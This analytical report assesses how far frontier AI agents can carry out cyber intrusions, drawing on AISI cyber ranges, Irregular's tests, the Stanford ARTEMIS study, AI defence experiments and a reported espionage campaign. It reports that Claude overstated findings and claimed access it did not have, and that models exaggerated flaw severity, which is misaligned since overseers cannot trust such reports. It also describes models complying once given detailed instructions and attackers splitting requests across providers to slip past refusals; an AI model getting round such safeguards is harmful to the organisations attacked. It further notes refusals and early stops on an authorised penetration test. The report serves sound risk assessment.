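Each task in the narrow suite, which became too easy in spring 2026, tests only one part of an attack. To test whole attacks, the AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an attacker must chain many steps together. Models were slower to master ranges than single tasks. In December 2025 the best models rarely got beyond the first stage of a range. A year later, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest range in every run that finished.

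### What a range adds to single tasks

The shopping-list puzzle has one flaw and one flag, and the instructions tell the agent where to look. Suppose instead that the agent has to reach the customer database of the company behind the site. It starts on one employee's laptop and doesn't know which other machines are on the network, which of them matter or in what order to approach them. It has to plan a route, revise it as it learns more, and keep track of what it finds, since a detail from the first hour may be useful only in the tenth. It also has to notice when a step has failed, because every later step may depend on it.

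In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) gives similar reasons for moving beyond capture-the-flag tasks. These tasks lack realism and complexity, and they represent defenders' monitoring poorly. The institute first adapted public puzzles, then began building its own networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

A long chain also magnifies small differences in reliability. The table assumes a 32-step attack in which every step has the same chance of success and a single failure ends the run.

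| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent that recognises its own failures and has tokens left to try again can get much further than its success rate at any one step suggests. With a 70% chance of success at each step and only one try, an agent would complete all 32 steps about once in 90,000 runs. With up to three tries at each step, it would complete them in 42% of runs.

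In practice, the steps of an attack vary in difficulty, and a model may be unable to complete some of them however often it tries. Ranges help show this because testers can count the steps a model completes before it stops. Capture-the-flag tasks usually give no partial credit for completed steps.

### The first three flags in 2025

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 report contains results from one range. The range has nine flags, which together make up a multi-step attack, but the report covers only the first three. Models were increasingly able to capture the first flag, the easiest of the three, but success rates for the second and third remained low.

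The published results show how models did on each flag in isolation, so they are more like scores on three small tasks than a score for one attack. Suppose a model captured the three flags 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. It could capture all three in one run at most 10% of the time, or 1.6% of the time if its results on the flags were independent. Having to capture the other six flags as well would reduce its chances further.

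A reader who saw only the same report's single-task results could easily have overestimated how close the models were to carrying out a whole attack.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In 2026 the institute published fuller results from two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. The institute credits the security company SpecterOps with helping to design and build both, in a statement printed in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps' advertisement for such ranges.

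Both ranges test assumed compromise, in which the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, so they don't show whether a model could have gained that foothold by itself. The designers also built a weak path into each network for the models to find.

According to AISI, both ranges lack the active defenders and defensive software that real organisations often have, and the tests do not penalise a model for actions that would set off a security alert. A model can therefore ignore the risk of detection and try again after every mistake.

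The institute has given two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert: 14 hours in its research paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and 20 hours in its April 2026 post on Mythos Preview. The gap is about half a doubling, or two to three months of progress if time horizons double every 4.7 months. Time-horizon estimates based on The Last Ones are therefore uncertain by at least that much.

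### Seven models from August 2024 to February 2026

The paper compares seven models released over 18 months. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026). With the same number of tokens, each generation of models did better than the one before.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or more than two-thirds. Counting steps makes a model look closer to the end than it is, because the paper estimates that those 22 steps would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours. If the run completed the steps in order, the last ten would take an expert about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes each for the first 22.

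Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. As on single tasks, multiplying the budget by the same factor brought roughly the same gain each time, with no sign of levelling off. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* points out that the person running the model can get this improvement by paying for more tokens, without any particular technical skill.

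The 59% is a relative increase, not a rise in percentage points. An increase of that size would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for that model with the larger budget.

Finishing the range with extra tokens alone would have been very expensive. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from a tenfold increase and was still 16 short. On the same trend, it would have needed roughly 400 times as many tokens again to average all 32 steps, and probably more, since the later steps take longer. A better model finished the range two months later with the same 100 million tokens.

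The models did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven, and no run completed more than three.

### The first complete attacks in spring 2026

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, equal to the best single run in the earlier paper.

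The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview completed across all ten runs, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's higher average therefore came mostly from the runs in which it got past the difficult part and finished the attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. AISI first reported two successes in ten attempts, and later three. In May, it published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

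| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had finished that range before.

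The improvement could also be smaller than it sounds. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising a model's success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the number of complete attacks, from three runs in ten to six.

Older models had fewer chances to finish. The institute gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each with up to 100 million tokens. Four other models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, got only five runs each with that budget, which made a rare success easier to miss. GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 never had more than 10 million tokens, but GPT-4o averaged only 1.7 steps, so it is very unlikely that it would have finished with a larger budget.

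Mythos Preview's April failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing sections before it reached the industrial equipment. The newer version must have got through both the office and industrial sections in its three complete runs. AISI thought scores on the ranges would probably keep rising if models were given more than 100 million tokens.

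Researchers outside the institute found similarly uneven results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested frontier models on an open set of several ranges in June. The models completed a fair share of the tasks and made progress through company-like internal networks. But their results varied widely between runs, and they had trouble with long sequences of actions after the first break-in. The lab judged them far from reliable at carrying out whole attacks.

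### Zero Energy

The institute had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as a simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

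The main difference from the earlier ranges is that the designers planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's technical report on the test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers worked out how attackers might approach it and planned its security accordingly. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the work took five months.

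When designers plant a route, they know that the range has a solution and roughly what it looks like. In Zero Energy, a model had to find a weakness that the designers had overlooked or failed to remove, which is closer to what a real intruder faces.

The institute tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest, served as the control.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
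| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. Headlines about a five-hour break-in refer to this run. The model's median time was almost three times as long. That was still well under half of GPT-6 Astra's median time, at about 40% of the cost.

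These are hours of computer time, and an attacker can run many copies at once. Twelve runs of median length would take about 185 hours one after another. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, which is at most 96 hours, so it must have done some of the runs at the same time.

Unlike the results from the spring, these leave little doubt that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But every run used the same network, and a model that can find one way through may well find the same way every time, so the results don't show how often it would succeed on other hardened networks.

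The models also worked in a way the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Solving a range with no planted route would probably require this, because recognising a familiar type of puzzle is no longer enough.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote on X: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The surprise is informative because the people who built the range knew the spring results well. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

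### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the test, so the AI Security Institute says the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. However, by December 2025 the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although much of that work concerned biology.

Zero Energy was hardened, but nobody was defending it. Hardening means removing weaknesses and restricting what each user and machine can do, and it works without anyone watching. Defending also requires staff or software to notice an intruder and respond, for example by cutting off a machine. A 15-hour run would give defenders plenty of time to do that.

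The institute also misconfigured the range, which gave the models a foothold inside the network. A run that used the foothold shows what a model can do once inside a hardened network, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have broken in from outside. Without the error, the models might have needed longer or failed more often.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so if it faced the same misconfigured network, the foothold created by the error doesn't explain the whole result. Finding and using such an error is a realistic part of the test, because even organisations that follow good practice make configuration errors. However, a network with no planted route can still contain mistakes.

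The result also matters for OpenAI's own safety rules. Under these, a model's cyber ability is "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

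Zero Energy is relevant to the second of these abilities. According to Constantin, the institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results are good evidence of a start-to-finish attack with no human direction, but they are less conclusive about "hardened targets" in the plural, because the test used a single network with an accidental weakness.

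### Open-weight models on the newer ranges

The skill needed for The Last Ones soon spread beyond a few companies. By August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, had concluded that open models, as well as closed ones, could complete an intrusion into a weakly defended company network.

On 8 December the institute added results from three new ranges with stronger security than its first two. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed model that Anthropic released in June, and the two performed about equally well. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so anyone could download a model this capable about five months after a closed model first reached that level.

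Neither model completed the institute's hardest range, so the Astra models were still clearly ahead of the best open-weight model. If the five-month lag held, an open-weight model that could solve Zero Energy would appear in spring 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards.

### How the ranges compare with single tasks

| Period | Single tasks | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 50% at apprentice level, first expert-level success | Low success rates after the first of nine flags |
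| February 2026 | About 85% at apprentice level | 9.8 of 32 steps on average with 10 million tokens, no complete attack |
| April and May 2026 | About 70% at expert level | Complete attacks on both weakly defended ranges |
| November and December 2026 | Suite too easy to measure the best models | Every completed run on a hardened range successful for two models |

Until early 2026, models did much worse on the ranges than on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 was in the top group on apprentice-level tasks, but even with 100 million tokens it got only halfway through The Last Ones on average. Much of this gap arises because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long attack.

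Results on the two kinds of test then improved together. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which broke the time horizon trend on single tasks, were also the first models to finish The Last Ones, in two or three of every ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had not finished it, and its average of about 50% on expert-level tasks was roughly 20 points lower than theirs.

Even then, the models did worse on the range than their single-task results suggest. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the longest single tasks with 2.5 million tokens. If that meant an 80% time horizon of ten hours, its success rate on the curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.6, would be about 75% for a 14-hour task and about 69% for a 20-hour task. The model's first version finished The Last Ones only 30% of the time, with 40 times as many tokens.

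One range can't show how large this lag is in general, because The Last Ones may be unusually hard or easy for its length. For the same reason, AISI did not use its ranges to estimate time horizons in May, when it had only two. The newer Mythos Preview's 60% is much closer to the prediction, so the lag may also have been short.

Tests on single tasks and on ranges also found similar gaps between open-weight and closed models. The institute's July study estimated the gap at four to seven months on single tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Mythos 5 by a similar amount on ranges. The gap should have been wider on ranges if open-weight developers had trained their models mainly to solve short puzzles.

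By late 2026, single tasks had become less informative than tests of whole attacks. Irregular found the same in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once. Irregular also used scenarios that require a full attack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on these scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

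That is a large improvement, but much less abrupt than the change from no successes to 11 out of 11 on Zero Energy. A single range can exaggerate the difference between two models if one barely fails to find a way through and the other barely succeeds. An average over several scenarios is a better guide to the general rate of progress, and GPT-6 Astra still failed about four times in ten on average. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a third set, in which Irregular tests models on real software and hardware.

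## What the figures imply for real intrusions

A high score on the AI Security Institute's tests shows that a model can do much of the technical work of an attack under favourable conditions. A real intruder also has to get in from outside, work on systems that nobody prepared for a test, avoid detection, deal with defenders' responses, and obtain a model that doesn't refuse. The institute's tests cover little of this. Experiments elsewhere and a few real cases cover some of the rest, and suggest that the best models already threaten badly protected organisations, while the danger to well-defended ones is much less certain.

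### From a score to an intrusion

An intrusion needs every step to succeed, so its probability is a product:

P(intrusion) = P(getting in) × P(not being stopped, once in) × P(finishing, if not stopped)

The results on simulated networks mainly concern how often a model finishes an attack when nobody stops it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets into 30% of the companies it tries, half of those fail to stop it, and it finishes 60% of the attacks that nobody stops. It would succeed against 9% of the companies it tries (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6).

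For any one company, a 9% chance of a successful attack is far less alarming than a 60% chance. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into could try 20 of them and have an 85% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The same test score can therefore mean a modest risk to each company and many victims overall.

| Step | Single tasks | Simulated networks |
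|---|---|---|
| Getting in from outside | Some website tasks, with planted flaws | Attacker starts with access |
| Working on unfamiliar systems | Practice systems only | Zero Energy had no planted route |
| Avoiding detection | Not tested | No penalty for setting off alerts |
| Coping with defenders | Not tested | No security team |
| Obtaining a model that doesn't refuse | Some versions had fewer restrictions | Safeguards disabled for Zero Energy |

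### Getting in from outside

The AI Security Institute's ranges leave out most of the break-in, because the attacker starts with access to the network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a configuration error on Zero Energy widened that access, although the models had no login credentials.

Better evidence on entry comes from Irregular, which gave GPT-6 Astra current, off-the-shelf products to attack and planted no flaws in them. The model found several zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, including a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database. Anyone who can reach an affected server over the network could use that flaw to run commands there. This gives outsiders a way in if a company exposes the database to the internet, but only someone already inside can use the flaw if the database sits behind other machines.

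A second flaw was in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps that code away from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary computer, the attacker would also need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

Breaking into a real system can also be much easier than completing an expert-level task. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A leaked password can be as useful to an intruder as a zero-day and takes far less skill to use, so a model with a poor expert-level score could still get into a careless organisation.

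### Working on unfamiliar systems

A task built on a real product may have no solution, unlike a capture-the-flag task. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, grouped by the difficulty Irregular expected.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

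GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. On Irregular's self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate. The drop from 100% to 38% gives a rough idea of how much results on self-contained tasks overstate a model's ability to attack real products. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in difficulty, and a failure on a real product may mean there was no flaw to find.

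Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the predicted difficulty levels don't reliably indicate how difficult a challenge is for a model. The gap between the two models is clearer than the differences between levels. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

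*Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) describes a test on a whole working network at Stanford University's computer science department. Ten professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, had ten hours to find, exploit and document flaws. Several AI agents received the same instructions. ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built for the test, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

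ARTEMIS found server controls that still had default passwords, and a shared folder through which an intruder could install a lasting back door. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS started extra agents to investigate, sometimes running eight at once. It was the only participant still reporting flaws after eight and a half hours.

The other agents did much less. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped after 17 minutes, and Claude Code refused the task. Models of the same generation could therefore look harmless or highly capable depending on the scaffold. This effect is much larger than the ten points the institute gained from two weeks of tuning.

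The experiment is weaker evidence about whether an agent could break in, because every participant started with a student's login. It also did not test whether an agent could stay hidden or steal data. The network, which Jones calls hardened, had default passwords on server controls. This is a basic lapse, and a bank's network might have fewer of them. Gray Swan, which ran the study with Stanford, also sells security testing for AI. Still, nobody had planted these flaws for an AI to find, so the result is stronger evidence about real networks than a score on a cyber range.

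### Avoiding detection

Irregular's shorter tasks include a set on evasion, or getting past security defences. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on these 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Between the same two models, the success rate rose from 94% to 100% on network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The evasion score rests on few tasks, since all three areas together have only 22, but it suggests that a model can get better at breaking in without getting better at evasion.

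AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in which an AI agent attacked a separate copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the live one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials and unexpected network traffic.

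An organisation with only the basic system would have noticed nothing. The advanced system did better, but the exercise was a search for faults rather than a test of stealth, so an attacker who told the agent to work slowly and avoid repeated attempts might have set off fewer alerts.

### Coping with defenders who respond

An alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested this by setting AI agents to defend simulated networks against an AI attacker, Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders watched logs and traffic, and could block connections, stop programs, change passwords and isolate machines. The table shows the attacker's results when Opus 4.6 also ran the defence.

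| Network | Defence | Attacker's result without defence | Attacker's result with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
| Small, 6 machines | Agents covering every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| Large, 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| Large, 30 machines | Agents covering every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
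| Enterprise exercise | One agent with access to all machines | 11 machines taken | About 6 machines taken |
| Military exercise | One agent with access to all machines | 16 machines taken | None taken |

The researchers summarise this as a reduction in the attacker's success *to* between 0 and 55%. *Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up from the same group (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), instead describes a reduction *by* 0 to 55%. That would mean the best defence only about halved the attacker's success, when it stopped the attack completely. The original wording is correct, but it covers only the better defences. With an agent on just one machine, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags.

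Some of the defenders' complete successes relied on measures that a real company couldn't accept. On the 30-machine network, they set every firewall to reject traffic by default, which made the servers unreachable. A shop that did the same would shut out its customers along with the intruder. The attacker also had only an hour on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks. In the enterprise and military exercises, the defender had administrators' passwords, a description of the network and a 30-minute head start.

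Quick detection alone was not enough. In the enterprise exercise, a smaller defending model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. But it then failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 machines, the same number as with no defence.

Balassone and colleagues ran 20 more experiments on the enterprise and military networks, again with Opus 4.6 attacking and an AI defending. They gave the attacker five profiles, each modelled on a known state hacking group. The attacker compromised the enterprise network in all ten attempts, while all ten attacks on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. In eight of the enterprise attacks, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to control them.

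The network therefore mattered more than the attacker's profile or the choice of defending model. Time may have mattered too, because each experiment lasted only about six hours. An unopposed attacker had needed about four hours to take the enterprise network but about 48 to take the military one. The researchers think more time would not have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans.

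Alias Robotics, the company behind both studies, makes alias2-mini, and its partner sells cyber ranges, so both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. The attacking model never finished The Last Ones. A model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra might beat the same defenders, though it could also run a better defence. The results show that active defence can completely change the outcome, but not how often it would in a working company.

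### Obtaining a model that does not refuse

The AI Security Institute disabled the cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the results don't show how hard it is for an attacker to get a model without those safeguards.

Getting past a model's safeguards was not very hard, at least in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 immediately refused the Stanford task when it ran inside Claude Code. The same model never refused inside ARTEMIS, and Jones reports that the researchers used no special tricks to bypass its safeguards. They had only given it detailed security instructions. Companies may have strengthened their safeguards since then, so this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

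An attacker can also divide the work into requests that look innocent. Testing a password or scanning a server is an ordinary task for someone who maintains a network, and only the whole sequence reveals an attack. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that an attacker could spread the requests across several AI companies, so that each company sees only some of them.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models. Safeguards on closed models may therefore give defenders more time, but only until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken four to seven months.

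### Attackers without expertise

Even a model that doesn't refuse requests is of limited use to someone who can't direct it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using AI on the same capture-the-flag tasks. In the first study, the research organisation RAND gave people up to eight hours and the best chatbots available in August 2025. The chatbots did not improve results by a statistically significant amount, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks, even among participants with some background in security.

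The researchers later gave the tasks to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process hung.

This is a striking change in less than a year, but the comparison can't show how much of it came from newer models and how much from using agents instead of chatbots. An agent can carry out an attack itself, while a chatbot can only advise.

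The researchers ran the agents themselves. It is reasonable to infer that novices could do the same, but the study didn't test this. On one task, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so at least one result involved accidental help. This could also happen in a real attack if an organisation hasn't fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. Their evidence supports this for exposed systems with known flaws. It doesn't cover organisations that respond to an attack, and the researchers call for tests with active defenders.

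### What real attacks have established

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. According to Irregular, the model did most of the hands-on work: exploring networks, exploiting weaknesses, moving between machines and collecting data.

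People set the objectives and broad limits, and built the software that connected Claude to hacking tools, most of which were familiar open-source programs. They also had to check Claude's results, which slowed the campaign. Claude regularly overstated its findings, claiming access it didn't have and presenting public information as an important discovery.

The case shows that a state-level group found a frontier model useful for most stages of a live operation, but not that the model could have run the campaign alone. The figure of about thirty counts targets, not successful break-ins, and the link to China is Anthropic's own assessment.

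These attackers were working in late 2025, when the best models failed half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks and had barely begun to complete expert-level ones. The attackers' own skill evidently made up for what the model lacked. A model can be useful to skilled attackers without scoring high, whereas an attacker with no skills needs it to do nearly everything.

A year later, in November 2026, the Prime Minister said that AI had likely enabled an attack on the UK's benefits department. The statement alone doesn't prove that AI played a role. It also doesn't establish what AI did, which could range from writing a convincing email to running the whole intrusion, or whether the attackers would have failed without AI.

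Individual cases also can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. Test scores rose sharply in the spring of 2026. Martin reported that September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the new models, some intrusions may not have been discovered yet, or the fixes may have worked.

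### Whether the scores overstate or understate the danger

The scores may overstate how well AI would do in real intrusions, partly because nobody defends the targets and most have a known solution. When Irregular removed the planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra's success fell to 38%. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added a defender to the military exercise, the number of compromised machines fell from 16 to zero.

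The prices are also incomplete, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy covers only the use of the model. A real attacker also needs people to choose targets, maintain the software, check the model's output, and turn stolen access into money or intelligence. The espionage campaign required at least some of this work. Criminals also face a risk of arrest that none of the tests include.

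The figures may also understate what a determined attacker could do, because the institute caps tokens and uses simple scaffolds in many of its tests, and such an attacker has no reason to do either. The ARTEMIS result shows how much more capability a purpose-built scaffold can reveal. According to KBY Technologies, the institute describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Failed attempts are also cheap. At $168 per attempt and the invented 9% success rate from earlier, each successful intrusion would cost about $1,900 in model use. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, the cost would be about $17,000, which an organised criminal group could still afford.

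The scores probably overstate the danger to a particular organisation with a competent security team. More tokens don't help an agent that defenders have cut off, and each new attempt gives them another chance to notice it. When an attacker targets many poorly protected organisations, the scores may well understate the danger, because the attacker can ignore the failures and many of the openings require little skill.

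### Using the same skills for defence

AISI studied its own cloud systems mainly to find weaknesses before an attacker did. Over two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for errors in a copy of the research platform. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

Three methods were tried. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the source code. In the second, an agent probed the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher worked alongside the model and approved every action.

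The second and third methods both found a serious error that nobody had noticed. By chaining five steps, an ordinary user could have reached other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers, who have since fixed the error, thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

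The code review was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than the model rated them or impossible to exploit in practice. The institute's most experienced engineers spent so long sorting the reports that code review took more human time than any other method. The espionage group had the same trouble with exaggerated results. For both attackers and defenders, having people check the results can cost more than running the model.

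AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on three defensive uses of AI: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The experiments with AI defenders give some support to strengthening systems in advance. Alias2-mini captured no flags when it attacked the eight networks in the main test set, but when it defended two of them, it protected as many flags as Opus 4.6 in every set-up except one, where the two models differed by one flag. Closing known gaps may therefore take a less capable model than finding a way through them.

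However, according to Martin, NCSC chief technology officer Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. The unreachable servers in the defence experiments illustrate one reason for caution, because a hospital can't let an agent cut off its patient records, while an attacker loses little if an agent breaks something.

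A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if attackers and defenders get comparable tools, the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment, or insiders. None of the AI Security Institute's published cyber tests covers insiders.

The UK government is also testing frontier models on its own defences. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) acknowledges that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding.

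### The National Cyber Security Centre's judgements

Official warnings have become more direct as the scores have risen. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC saw "a realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if security measures failed to keep pace. It also expected a divide between organisations that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that didn't.

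In autumn 2026, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* judged AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. That fits the espionage campaign, which had an old aim but was new in how much of the work the model did.

Other warnings that autumn went further. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a breach of the country's cyber defences was likely (Collins, 2026). NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and said that underinvestment in technology had left longstanding weaknesses open. The institute's tests only partly support these forecasts. Models have completed Cooling Tower, the institute's simulated industrial system, but it had no active defenders.

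The NCSC gave the most specific judgement on 1 December 2026, after the Zero Energy result, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As KBY Technologies quotes it, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some UK company networks. The risk is greatest for companies that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC adds that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

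"A proportion" could mean a few networks or a great many, and the NCSC's judgement is about what models could do, not what attackers are doing. The judgement isn't fully independent of the institute's results, since the NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy and was responding to that test. But the NCSC has more to go on than test scores. Its formal assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) explains.

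The judgement also matches the evidence from outside the institute. Models have repeatedly found default passwords, exposed credentials and unpatched software, which basic security measures are meant to remove. There is much less evidence on networks that have fixed these weaknesses and have people monitoring them.

The NCSC advises organisations to take systems off the internet where they can and to patch the rest within hours rather than days. It considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027.
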